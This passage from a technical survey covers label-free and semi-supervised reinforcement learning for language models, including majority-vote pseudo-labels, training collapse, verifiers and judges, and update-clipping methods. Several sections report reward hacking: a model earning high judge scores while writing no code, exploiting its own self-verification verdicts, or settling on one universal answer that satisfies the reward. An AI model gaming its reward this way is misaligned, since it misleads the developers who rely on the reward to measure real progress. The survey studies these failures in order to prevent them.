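Wang and colleagues report that the method ranked first in 28 of 30 combinations of model and test and never failed in training. With 16 responses to each version, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the grade-school math problems in GSM8K rose from 60.5% to 91.6%. Those figures compare the model before and after training, so they do not isolate the harmonic mean's contribution.

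An outside comparison was less favourable to paraphrases. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* tested Co-Reward, an earlier version of Co-rewarding-I, on five models and six test sets. Co-Reward beat plain voting in only two of the 30 combinations of model and test set. The comparison did not include *Self-Harmony*.

### Leaving out or weakening doubtful labels

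FixMatch discards pseudo-labels below a confidence threshold, and a minimum vote share does the same for a language model. With a minimum of 60%, the 4–3–1 question would contribute nothing to training.

Shafayat and colleagues ranked the DAPO problems by the original model's vote share and trained on the top third. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did not collapse over three passes through this subset, and it reached accuracy comparable to training on the whole collection with true answers. The same subset worked for Qwen3-14B-Base. However, when Yu and colleagues applied the method to Qwen3-4B-Base, the method averaged 42.8%, only 0.6 points above plain voting.

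Training on the easy subset may be stable partly because it provides little training signal. The vote reward quickly approached 1 and settled at around 0.9, so the model had little left to learn from most questions. Shafayat and colleagues acknowledge that the model could still collapse with more training.

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, combine a threshold with negative labels in a method called SCRL. One motive is that GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies weak votes. When half of the responses match the label, each matching response gets an advantage of 1.0. When only one in eight matches, it gets 2.6. SCRL therefore applies two rules:

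1. The leading answer becomes a positive label only if its vote share is at least 37.5% and its lead over the second answer is more than 12.5 percentage points.
2. An answer becomes a negative label if its share is below 12.5% and the model's average token entropy while writing it was at least as high as the average for the question.

The second condition in the negative rule protects rare answers that the model wrote confidently. In the 4–3–1 example, A has 50% of the votes but leads by exactly 12.5 points, so it does not qualify as a positive label. C has exactly 12.5% of the votes, so it does not qualify as a negative label.

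The published formulas imply that the question still influences training noticeably, although it should then have almost no effect. The reward also includes a small entropy term, −0.1 × (the answer's average entropy − the question's average), which applies to every response. If the average entropies are 0.24 for A, 0.28 for B and 0.30 for C, the rewards differ by at most 0.006. GRPO then divides by the rewards' standard deviation, which produces advantages of +0.96, −0.75 and −1.61. Plain voting gives +1, −1 and −1 after the same division. Unless the software treats such cases separately, SCRL replaces the close vote with a preference for whichever answer the model wrote most confidently.

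| Test | Qwen2.5-3B, plain voting | Qwen2.5-3B, SCRL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, plain voting | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 2.6% | 8.4% | 16.8% | 26.9% |
| AMC | 39.4% | 41.5% | 65.7% | 66.9% |
| MATH-500 | 66.9% | 68.2% | 85.7% | 85.6% |
| Minerva | 31.6% | 29.5% | 14.5% (peak) | 41.6% |
| GPQA | 25.0% | 25.7% | 25.5% | 25.4% |

*Accuracy after training on the test questions, with 32 votes per question.*

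The average gain for the larger model is 7.7 points, but most of it comes from Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems on which plain voting broke down. Without Minerva the gain is 2.8 points, nearly all of it from the 30 questions of AIME 2025. The smaller model did worse with SCRL on Minerva. Yan and colleagues suggest that differences in how the right answer was rounded or written split its votes, so often no answer met the threshold and the model had no positive label.

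The negative labels seem to contribute more to accuracy than the threshold does. For the smaller model on AMC, removing the threshold left accuracy almost unchanged, at 41.8%, while removing the negative labels reduced it to 37.7%. On AIME 2025, accuracy fell from 8.4% to 3.9% without the threshold and to 1.2% without the negative labels. The negative labels were almost always accurate, as one would expect, because only answers with less than an eighth of the votes received them. For the same reason, they cannot correct a popular wrong answer.

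*RESTRAIN* keeps every answer in play instead of choosing one. It changes the update in three ways:

1. It treats each distinct answer in turn as the label, calculates the GRPO loss for each, and averages the losses with weights that depend on the vote shares.
2. If the leading answer has too few votes, it sets all rewards to zero and subtracts a constant from every advantage.
3. It multiplies the update for each question by a fixed weight based on the original model's vote share.

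If the weights in the first rule equalled the vote shares, the 4–3–1 question would give advantages of +0.16 for A, −0.06 for B and −0.46 for C. A still gains, but B loses very little. The second rule is harder to interpret because subtracting the same amount from every advantage leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. Any effect must therefore come from details such as clipping and the small number of samples.

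When models were trained on the DAPO problems, *RESTRAIN* outperformed plain voting. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 51.0% on the six tests with *RESTRAIN*, 42.2% with plain voting and 51.4% with true answers. *RESTRAIN* nearly matched true answers largely because of one science test, on which the model scored 80.9% with *RESTRAIN* and 73.7% with true answers. On the four mathematics tests alone, it averaged 46.1% with *RESTRAIN*, 40.0% with plain voting and 49.0% with true answers. The gain over plain voting was smaller for OctoThinker, whose average on the six tests rose from 30.6% to 35.8%. When the Qwen model was trained on 5,000 synthetic problems instead, it averaged 49.5% with *RESTRAIN* and 41.8% with plain voting.

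PC-Dr.DPO, the method proposed in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, weakens updates from divided votes. It pairs responses that end in the pseudo-label with responses that do not, and trains on the pairs with a modified form of direct preference optimization. For a question with N pairs, the loss is

L = −β · log[ (1/N) Σ νᵢ^(1/β) ], with β = 2 × the leading answer's vote share

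νᵢ is the probability that the current model, measured against its reference, prefers the response with the pseudo-label. A small β concentrates the update on pairs that the model already ranks as the label does, and these pairs change the model less. The question with the 4–3–1 vote split gets a β of 1, and a question with seven votes out of eight gets 1.75.

The weighting has limited opportunity to affect training. The reference is the model from the start of the step, so every ν starts at exactly 0.5 and all pairs initially have equal weight, whatever β is. The weights diverge only after updates on other questions in the batch have changed the model. Even so, using a constant β reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 45.8% to 42.0% on AMC and from 73.3% to 72.3% on MATH-500. AMC has 83 questions, so the larger difference is about three questions.

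Two other parts of the method may matter as much. PC-Dr.DPO chooses as the label the answer whose responses gained the most total log-probability in the latest update, rather than the answer with the most votes. This favours answers that training is already reinforcing. The method also stores the responses to a question when they first become unanimous. If the model's leading answer later changes, the method fine-tunes the model on the stored responses instead of the new label. Without this cache, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH-500 was 56.3% instead of 58.4%.

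PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of the 30 combinations of model and test. These were 18 wins, four ties, and two cases in which every method collapsed.

### Whether the runs were long enough

He et al. found that training with plain voting collapsed even with their most stable settings, after about 1,000 steps of 64 questions each. A method presented as preventing collapse should at least remain stable over a comparable amount of training.

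Co-rewarding-II's longest runs covered about 42,000 questions, counting repeats, while the collapse that He and colleagues observed came after about 64,000. Under Zhang and colleagues' settings, plain voting collapsed within 42,000 questions, so Co-rewarding-II's moving-average teacher delayed collapse. It is unknown whether it would outlast carefully tuned plain voting. The run on the easy subset covered only about 17,000 questions, although plain voting on the full collection had peaked after fewer than 10,000.

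SCRL trained for 10 to 80 episodes on sets of at most 500 questions. Such small sets are a weak test of stability, because training with plain voting often stays stable on them too.

The longest test ran PC-Dr.DPO for 80 passes over 1,351 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, or about 3,400 steps. The accuracies below were measured at the end of training, so they reflect any decline after an early peak. All five models are instruction-tuned.

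| Model | Before training | Plain voting | Co-Reward | PC-Dr.DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 39.5% | 10.9% | 10.8% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.6% | 46.0% | collapsed | 64.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.4% | 76.1% | 73.7% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 55.2% | 65.9% | 71.0% | 69.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 43.5% | collapsed | 35.8% | 45.8% |

PC-Dr.DPO was the only method that finished above the original model in all five cases. This is the best evidence of lasting stability among these remedies, although it comes from repeated training on one fixed set. The experiment does not show which part of the method was responsible, but the cache is a plausible candidate because it makes the first unanimous answer to each question nearly a stored label.

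A method's incentives indicate its long-term behaviour better than a short training run does. The table covers the case of a model that gives the same answer to every question.

| Method | Does one universal answer satisfy the training signal? | What could replace a wrong majority label? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain voting | Yes | Learning from other questions |
| Stored labels | No | Nothing |
| Moving-average teacher | Only once the teacher gives that answer too | Learning from other questions, after a delay |
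| Co-rewarding-I | Yes | A paraphrase on which the error loses the vote |
| *Self-Harmony* | Yes | A paraphrase on which the error loses support |
| Easiest third of prompts | Yes | Learning from other questions |
| SCRL | Yes | Learning from other questions |
| *RESTRAIN* | Yes | Learning from other questions, helped by partial credit for minority answers |
| PC-Dr.DPO | Not on questions with a different cached answer | Learning from other questions, until the cache fixes the answer |

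Stored labels are the clearest exception to the general finding that prolonged training leads to collapse. The model cannot change these labels by changing its votes, so prolonged training pushes it towards the original majority answers, including the wrong ones.

### When the majority is wrong from the start

Suppose B is the correct answer to the 4–3–1 question. Plain voting and stored labels train the model towards A. A strict threshold skips the question, so the model isn't trained on the wrong answer but learns nothing from the question either. *Self-Harmony* selects B with the paraphrase votes given earlier. If the paraphrase had also received four votes for A, three for B and one for C, *Self-Harmony* would select A too.

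A wrong majority is more dangerous when it is larger, because it looks more reliable. If six of the eight responses had ended in A, the question would pass SCRL's threshold, and *RESTRAIN* and PC-Dr.DPO would treat the label as more reliable. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* states that there is generally no way to identify a wrong majority without outside supervision.

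Votes, token probabilities and responses to paraphrases can look the same whether the majority answer is right or wrong. A rule that uses only the model's output can therefore work on average only if correct answers tend to be more common than wrong ones, more consistent across paraphrases, lower in entropy or different in some other measurable way. Training can weaken any of these tendencies because it rewards the model for giving its chosen answers the same properties, even when those answers are wrong.

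The methods draw on different evidence. A slower teacher and a threshold reuse the votes from plain voting. SCRL adds token entropy, and paraphrasing adds the model's responses to questions it has not yet answered. Co-rewarding-I also gets outside help from a larger model, which rewrites the questions and may make them clearer.

These methods all failed when a model could solve almost none of the questions at the start. The two models that collapsed under plain voting on AIME 2025 had initially solved under 1% of its questions, and they also collapsed with an entropy reward, Co-Reward and PC-Dr.DPO.

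## Adding true labels or an outside check

Votes and confidence can look the same whether a model's majority answer is right or wrong. Comparing the majority answer with a true answer from a person, a program or a more capable model shows which it is.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested how much of the instability comes from wrong majority answers. They trained three Qwen3 base models on the DAPO mathematics problems with majority-vote rewards, and accuracy rose and then fell sharply. When they repeated the runs but used the answer key to leave out every prompt whose majority answer was wrong, training stayed stable.

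*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that the harm from wrong majority-vote labels depends less on how many there are than on whether the errors on different prompts push the model in the same direction. Each update adds up the gradients from many prompts, so unrelated errors can partly cancel, while a shared error such as answering 0 to everything accumulates. Training on true answers still ended with more accurate majorities on held-out problems than training on majority-vote labels.

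### Mixing true answers with votes

The simplest way to use a few true labels is to reward correct answers on the labelled prompts and majority answers on the rest, much as FixMatch puts labelled images in every batch. But the model can still get a higher reward by giving the same wrong answer to every prompt. Suppose a quarter of the prompts have labels, and the model is right 50% of the time on those and agrees with its own majority 70% of the time on the others. Its average reward is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.65. If it gives the same wrong answer to every prompt, it gets no reward on the labelled prompts and the full reward on the others, for an average of 0.75. The labelled prompts then can't correct it, because all eight responses in a group are wrong and so have zero advantage.

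Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TRAPO*, found that such a mixture gained nothing over the labelled prompts alone. Their method, TraPO, therefore uses the labelled prompts to decide which votes to trust:

1. In each pass through the data, the model writes eight responses to every prompt. During the first few passes, the trainer uses only the labelled prompts.
2. For each labelled prompt, the program records the share of responses that are correct. For each unlabelled prompt, it records the share that agree with the majority. The shares from successive passes form a learning curve.
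3. The program averages the curves of the labelled prompts and computes the cosine similarity between this average and the curve of each unlabelled prompt.
4. It keeps the 10% of unlabelled prompts with the highest similarity, plus any others above a fixed threshold, and adds their curves to the average.
5. The trainer updates the model on the labelled prompts with true-answer rewards and on the selected prompts with majority-vote rewards.

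If P is an unlabelled prompt's curve and R is the reference curve, the similarity after t passes is

Σ PₛRₛ / ( √(Σ Pₛ²) · √(Σ Rₛ²) ), summed over passes s = 1 to t

This is a weak test as published. Suppose the reference rises from 0.2 to 0.6 in five equal steps. A vote share that rises from 0.4 to 0.8 has a similarity of 0.99, but one that falls from 0.8 to 0.4 still has 0.84. Yang and colleagues used thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5, which would admit almost every prompt. Yet average accuracy in their tests was 39.4% with a threshold of 0.1, 42.6% with 0.5 and 39.6% with 0.7, so the software may calculate similarity differently than the paper describes. A wrong majority can also gain votes along a curve that looks like successful learning, so the filter can only work on average. It does seem to do so, since accuracy was over 40% higher on the tenth of prompts with the most similar curves than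 on the tenth with the least similar.

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems from OpenR1-Math. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests and on three tests of science and general knowledge.

| Training data | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 19.0% | 15.4% |
| 45,000 unlabelled, majority vote | 38.2% | 52.4% |
| 1,000 labelled | 39.4% | 52.1% |
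| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled, simple mixture | 39.2% | 50.2% |
| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled, TraPO | 42.6% | 56.1% |
| 4,000 labelled | 43.1% | 56.7% |
| 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled, TraPO | 45.6% | 59.7% |
| 45,000 labelled | 45.5% | 57.3% |

The 4,000-label run scored lower than full supervision on AIME 2024 (24.3% against 25.1%) and AMC (60.0% against 62.0%), and the same on Minerva, although Yang and colleagues describe it as better on all benchmarks. The mathematics averages differed by 0.1 points, which is less than the variation of about 0.4 points across three repeats of a smaller TraPO run. The comparison may also favour the smaller dataset because, as they note, many passes over a small set can beat fewer passes over a large one.

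The gain from extra labels was modest once there were a few thousand:

| Total prompts | 12.5% labelled | 25% labelled | 50% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 39.7% | 40.6% | 39.1% |
| 4,000 | 41.7% | 42.6% | 43.8% |
| 16,000 | 44.1% | 45.6% | 45.9% |

*TraPO's average accuracy on the six mathematics tests.*

All these figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they measure peak accuracy rather than how long it lasted. The evidence on stability comes from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which kept improving with TraPO but collapsed within tens of steps without labels. The gain was small, however. With 1,000 labelled mathematics problems and 1,000 unlabelled problems from other subjects, it averaged 20.7% in mathematics with TraPO, compared with 19.5% for majority voting and 17.1% before training. Yang and colleagues recommend the method mainly for models that already learn well from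 the labelled prompts, since otherwise the reference curve is a poor guide.

### Choosing which prompts to label

TraPO starts with a random set of labels. Wang and colleagues instead choose which prompts to label during training, a setting they call reinforcement learning with active verifiable rewards (RLAVR). They value a label by how much it would change the update. They measure this with the corrective advantage gap, ‖A − Ã‖, which is the distance between the list of advantages the responses would get from the true answer (A) and the list they get from the vote (Ã).

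The table works this out for groups of eight responses, with GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

| Votes | Correct answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4–3–1 | The answer with four votes | 0 |
| 4–3–1 | The answer with three votes | 5.3 |
| 4–3–1 | The answer with one vote | 4.7 |
| 4–3–1 | None of them | 2.8 |
| 7–1 | The answer with one vote | 5.7 |
| 8–0 | None of them | 0 |

A true label helps most when nearly all of the model's responses agree on a wrong answer but an occasional one is right. The common rule of labelling the prompts with the most divided votes therefore works poorly here, because it passes over the 7–1 group. If every response is wrong, a true label cannot make the right answer more probable. It can only remove the reward for the wrong majority, which gives the gap of 2.8 in the fourth row. When all the responses give the same wrong answer, as in the last row, neither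 the vote nor the label produces an update, so adding the label changes nothing.

The gap depends on the true answer, so a developer cannot calculate it before obtaining the label. Wang and colleagues' method, CARE, estimates it with two small neural networks that take as input the model's internal activations, the spread of votes and the response lengths. The first network estimates the probability that the majority is right. CARE trains on the most reliable 10% to 25% of votes, weighting each by this probability. For the remaining prompts, the second network predicts how many minority responses are correct, which gives an estimate of the gap. CARE then requests true answers for the prompts with the largest predicted gaps, up to 20% of the batch, and drops the rest. Each new label also helps train the two networks.

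| Method | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Phi4-mini-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% | 26.3% |
| 20% random labels, votes for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% | 26.2% |
| 20% labels with the largest true gaps, votes for the rest | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% | 27.6% |
| CARE, 20% labels | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% | 30.1% |
| All true labels | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% | 30.1% |

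*Average accuracy on six mathematics tests after training on the DAPO problems.*

Adding true labels for randomly chosen prompts barely helped when votes supplied the rest, which agrees with the result for simple mixtures in *TRAPO*. CARE also beat the third method, which used the answer key to find the best prompts to label. This is probably because CARE drops doubtful votes while the other method trains on them. Training on only the labelled prompts also beat adding votes for the rest. On Knights and Knaves logic puzzles, the smallest model did best with no votes. It averaged 21.0% with CARE, 20.9% with true labels for every prompt and 3.6% with majority voting.

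The 20% budget applies to each batch, and training made two passes through the data. If CARE selected different prompts in the second pass, it could have used true answers for up to 40% of the prompts.

### Verifiers and judges

A few labels can also train a verifier that judges the remaining responses. Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels*, had Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct solve 200 problems with known answers and fine-tuned a copy of it to predict whether each solution was correct. The copy then judged solutions to 100,000 unlabelled problems. Kato and colleagues kept the 2,911 solutions it was most confident were correct and fine-tuned the original model on those and the 200 labelled problems.

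Accuracy was 30.1%, compared with 26.6% after fine-tuning on the 200 labelled problems alone and 30.6% with 3,000 labelled problems. The test had 500 problems, so the gain of 3.5 points amounts to about 17 problems and could partly be chance. The method also used another 500 labelled problems to decide when to stop training. Because there was only one round of fine-tuning, the model could not learn what the verifier wrongly accepts. In reinforcement learning, a verifier trained once on 200 problems would soon have to judge responses unlike its training data. CARE reduces this risk by retraining its networks on new labels throughout the run.

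A larger model can act as the judge without task-specific training. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, Shen, Tu and Wang (2026) ask the judge whether a solution is correct and use its probability of answering "Yes" rather than "No" as the reward. They set low values to zero, and combine this reward on unlabelled problems with verified rewards on labelled ones.

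Galactica-125M reached 30.5% on GSM8K with verified rewards alone, 33.1% with judge rewards on a much larger unlabelled set, and 35.1% with both. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions, Qwen3-0.6B reached 10.7%, 15.5% and 16.7%, respectively.

The verified rewards may matter more for stability than for accuracy. Shen and colleagues trained two small models on SVAMP, another set of school mathematics problems, with either the judge or a pretrained scoring model as the only source of reward. Three of these four runs collapsed, while none of the six runs that added verified rewards did.

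Before training, the judge was given one correct and one incorrect solution to the same SVAMP problem, and it scored the correct one higher 93% of the time. But those solutions came from a model that had not yet trained against the judge. In one example from a collapsed run, the model wrote no code after the function's opening lines and still received a high score. Shen and colleagues tried giving zero to programs shorter than four lines, but this sometimes left the model with no reward to learn from. In some runs, the model also continued to exploit the judge on unlabelled problems while its rewards on the labelled ones looked reasonable, so good results on labelled training prompts do not prove that the judge is working elsewhere.

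### Checks that a program can carry out

Some tasks allow an exact check without an answer key, because checking a solution is much easier than finding one. He and colleagues describe several:

- **Execution:** A computer runs the model's program on test inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. The reward is only as good as the tests, since a program can pass them all and fail on other inputs.
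- **Proof checking:** Software such as Lean checks every step of a formal proof. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system, trained in this way on millions of problems that had been translated automatically into formal language. If a translation is wrong, the model can earn the reward by proving a different theorem.
- **Arithmetic:** A program can test a proposed integral by comparing numerical values at sample points, or work out whether an expression equals a target.

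Unlike a majority vote, these checks do not weaken as the model changes, but they can still have gaps. In the Countdown puzzle, for example, the player must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as using 4, 7 and 25 to make 53. The expression 4 × 7 + 25 is correct, but a checker that tests only the value would also accept "53". The checker must also check that the expression uses each given number exactly once.

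### He et al.'s self-verification experiment

He et al. used Countdown puzzles to test whether a model can check its own answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles and tested them on 1,000 others. After the model wrote an expression, they prompted the same model to check the numbers used, whether the expression was valid, and its value, and then to answer true or false.

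Only part of this reward is external, although He and colleagues present it as an external reward. The puzzle supplies the given numbers, the target and the rules, which together determine whether an expression is correct. The model then judges the expression by doing the arithmetic itself, and it can make mistakes. He and colleagues used an exact scoring program to supply the reward in a comparison run and to measure how often the model's verdicts were right. The program probably did not also set the reward for self-verification, although one sentence in the paper could mean that it did. The paper separately reports a self-verification reward "used during training" and its accuracy, which would always have been 100% if the program had set that reward.

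Both models became more accurate with self-verification than with a reward for low entropy. The share of correct rewards fell around step 200, which He and colleagues interpret as the model trying to exploit its own verdicts. The share then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the true success rate kept rising.

The recovery alone is weak evidence of better checking. A model that answered "true" to everything would give correct rewards 60% of the time once 60% of its expressions were right. The steady rise in true success is more convincing, because uninformative rewards would be unlikely to produce it.

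Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned only with the longer of two checking prompts, which told it to judge the given expression rather than look for a new one, and to reject anything that was not valid arithmetic. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B learned with both. It started above 60% accuracy, already higher than the base model's final score, and finished above 80%. Self-verification therefore requires a model that can follow checking instructions before training starts. Countdown is also unusually easy to check because its rules are explicit and the arithmetic is short. Essays and advice have no such rules, so the model's verdict is again only an opinion about its own work.

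### A labelling budget for 10,000 prompts

Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts, no program that can check the answers, and money for 2,000 labels. The following plan combines the lessons from TraPO and CARE:

1. Label 300 random prompts and keep them out of training. They show how often the majority is right, to within about six percentage points, and later whether true accuracy is still rising.
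2. Label another 500 random prompts. Use them for the warm-up and to train a filter that estimates which votes are reliable.
3. Spend the remaining 1,200 labels in instalments during training, on prompts where the majority is probably wrong but some responses are probably right.
4. Train on the most reliable quarter of the remaining 8,000 votes and drop the others.

Assume that the majority is right on 60% of prompts but wrong on 80% of the 1,200 chosen prompts, and that the votes the filter selects are right 90% of the time. The table compares this plan with three alternatives, all of which keep the same 300 prompts out of training.

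| Plan | True labels in training | Votes in training | Wrong votes | Wrong labels as a share of training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for everything | 0 | 9,700 | 3,880 | 40% |
| Random labels, votes for the rest | 1,700 | 8,000 | 3,200 | 33% |
| Chosen labels, votes for the rest | 1,700 | 8,000 | 2,720 | 28% |
| Chosen labels, most reliable quarter of votes | 1,700 | 2,000 | 200 | 5% |

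Choosing the labels well removes 480 more wrong votes than choosing at random, and dropping doubtful votes removes another 2,520. The result depends on the filter's accuracy, which the developer can test on the 300 held-out prompts at no extra cost. The filter would select about 75 of them, enough to distinguish a filter that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 60%. If the filter does poorly, training on the 1,700 true labels alone is safer.

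The plan does little for the hardest prompts. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight responses contain no correct answer. For those groups, a true label has the same effect as dropping the prompt. Such problems need worked solutions, hints or easier problems that lead up to them, so labelling them can wait until the model solves them occasionally.

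## Limiting how far each reinforcement learning update goes

A reinforcement learning run can collapse even when every reward is correct, because the trainer updates the current model on responses from an older version. The usual per-token correction for this mismatch works only while the two versions stay close, so several methods limit how far each update moves the model.

### Why the standard update is an approximation

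Importance sampling can correct exactly for the difference between the two versions. If the sampler's older policy is μ_old and the current policy is π_new, the average reward of the current policy is

J = E[ R(y) · π_new(y) / μ_old(y) ]

where R is the reward and the average runs over responses y from the older policy. This ratio varies too widely to use directly, so Zheng and colleagues write each token's ratio as 1 + δₜ and multiply out the product for a response of T tokens:

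(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂) … (1 + δ_T) = 1 + Σ δₜ + products of two or more δs

If every δ is tiny, the products are negligible. Dropping them and taking the gradient leaves

∇J ≈ E[ R(y) · Σ (1 + δₜ) · ∇ log π_new(yₜ) ]

This is the usual update, which weights each token by its own ratio. It is a first-order approximation that is exact when the two policies are identical and becomes less accurate as the δs grow or the response gets longer.

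Suppose every token ratio is 1.001. For a response of 100 tokens, the true ratio is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.10. For 8,000 tokens, the true ratio is about 2,970 and the approximation gives 9. The gradients differ even more, because the exact one would multiply the 8,000-token response's contribution by about 2,970, while the approximate one multiplies it by about 1.

The example is a worst case because all the ratios deviate in the same direction. If each ratio were randomly 0.1% above or below 1, the deviations would mostly cancel, and the true ratio for 8,000 tokens would typically be within about 9% of 1. Real updates fall between these two cases because rewarding a response raises the probability of many of its tokens at once.

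### Clipping individual tokens

PPO limits the change with clipping. For each token, it maximises

min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

Here A is the advantage, r is the token's importance ratio, and "clip" replaces r with the nearest bound if r is outside the range. With the usual ε of 0.2, a token stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by more than 20% in a good response or fallen by more than 20% in a bad one. If the probability has moved the wrong way, the token still contributes, so the update can reverse the change.

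A token's probability can still move outside the clipping bounds, because clipping removes only that token's own contribution to the gradient, and updates on other tokens change the same weights. Clipping also has no effect on the first update after sampling, when every r is 1 apart from any mismatch between the sampler and the trainer.

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, keeps the lower bound at 0.8 but raises the upper one from 1.2 to 1.28. The bounds limit the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, so they restrict rare tokens most. With an upper bound of 1.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before PPO clips it, whereas a token at 90% can reach 100% without being clipped. The higher bound gives rare tokens slightly more room, which helps to keep responses varied. Khatri and colleagues found that raising the upper bound improved the model's estimated final accuracy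 up to a point and then reduced it.

A slightly higher bound was not enough for MiniMax, a Chinese AI company that made 16 updates on each batch. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often mark a change of direction in the reasoning, were rare in the base model. Their ratios tended to be high after the first update, so clipping excluded them from the rest. MiniMax's alternative, CISPO, keeps every token and limits its weight instead:

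min(r, c) · A · ∇ log π_new(yₜ)

If a token in a good response has a ratio of 1.5, PPO drops it from the update, while CISPO with a cap c of 5 gives it a weight of 1.5. In a test with Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO matched DAPO's accuracy on AIME 2024 in half the steps. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that MiniMax still used CISPO for its later models.

### Clipping or dropping whole responses

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), from Alibaba's Qwen team, applies clipping to the response as a whole. *HISPO* (2026) gives its ratio as the geometric mean of the token ratios:

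s = ( r₁ · r₂ · … · r_T )^(1/T)

If every token ratio is 1.001, s is also 1.001, however long the response is. Because averaging keeps s so close to 1, the bounds on s must be much tighter than PPO's. The original bounds were a few ten-thousandths from 1, but Khatri and colleagues got better results with bounds about ten times as wide.

With such tight bounds, the weight s hardly matters. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed the weights from GSPO but kept the clipping. The learning curves with and without the weights mostly overlapped, so the clipping seems to account for most of the method's benefit.

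Averaging can also hide a single extreme token. A token ratio of 3 in a response of 4,000 tokens raises s only to about 1.0003 if the other ratios are 1. Trust region masking drops the whole response if any one token has changed too much. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) bases this rule on an analysis of how far the true improvement in reward can differ from the improvement the per-token objective predicts.

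The classical limit on this error is T(T − 1)δ, where δ is now the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies at any token. Li and colleagues derive tighter limits, shown here for T = 4,096 tokens and δ = 0.0001.

| Limit on the error | Growth with length | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | T² | 1,677 |
| Adding up the divergence token by token | T^1.5 | 35 |
| Using the divergence of the whole response, 0.01 | T | 8.2 |
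| The same, with a second measure of divergence | T | 4.1 |

This is a large improvement, but a possible error of 4.1 still guarantees nothing, because the reward in the analysis never exceeds 1. Both divergences would have to be about ten times smaller to bring the third limit below 1.

Li and colleagues explain that masking does not provide a guarantee either. If no token anywhere exceeds the threshold, there is nothing to mask, and if some do, the limits no longer apply. Masking can still remove the noisiest responses and show how often the policies disagree badly. Li and colleagues recommend checking that at least 70% of responses pass.

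In the runs with Qwen3-8B-Base, masking kept training stable with a threshold of 0.05, which is 500 times the δ in the table. Looser thresholds on the largest and the average divergence kept training stable only when used together. Ordinary PPO clipping made the instability worse. One likely reason is that PPO does not clip a token with a negative advantage and a very high ratio. If the sampler gave such a token a probability of 0.001 and the trainer gives it 0.9, the update pushes it down with 900 times the normal weight.

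In a summary for a 2026 conference, Li and colleagues say that masking completely eliminates training collapse, but their mathematics runs with one 8-billion-parameter model are too narrow to establish this. Masking is also biased against long responses. If each token had a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, masking would drop about 4% of responses with 4,096 tokens and 28% of those with 32,768.

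| Method | What it limits | What happens beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO and GRPO | Each token's ratio | The token stops contributing |
| DAPO | Each token's ratio, with more room to rise | The token stops contributing |
| CISPO | Each token's weight | The token contributes with the maximum weight |
| GSPO | The geometric mean of the response's token ratios | The whole response stops contributing |
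| Trust region masking | The largest divergence at any token | The whole response stops contributing |

### Why mixture-of-experts models need more than clipping

Many large language models are mixtures of experts, in which some layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router activates only the highest-scoring few for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts per layer and uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. If two experts have nearly equal scores near the cut-off for activation, a tiny change in the weights or in rounding can replace one with the other, and the token's probability can then jump even though the model has barely changed.

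*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared expert routing in a sampler and a trainer with the same weights. About 10% of routers selected different experts, and 94% of tokens went through a different expert in at least one layer.

Routing replay records the experts used for each token and makes the trainer use them again. It has two main versions:

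- **Vanilla routing replay (R2)** records the experts that the trainer chooses with the old weights. This prevents the choice from changing between updates on the same batch.
- **Rollout routing replay (R3)**, which Ma and colleagues introduced, records the experts that the sampler chose. This also removes differences in routing between the sampler and the trainer.

Replay fixes only which experts the trainer uses. The trainer still computes how much weight each one gets, so the router continues to learn.

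Using the recorded experts can bias training, because the trainer improves the model as it behaves with those experts, while in normal use the router selects the experts. R2 causes no bias in the first update on a batch, since the trainer would have selected the same experts anyway, but R3 can cause bias from the first update.

### The Qwen experiments

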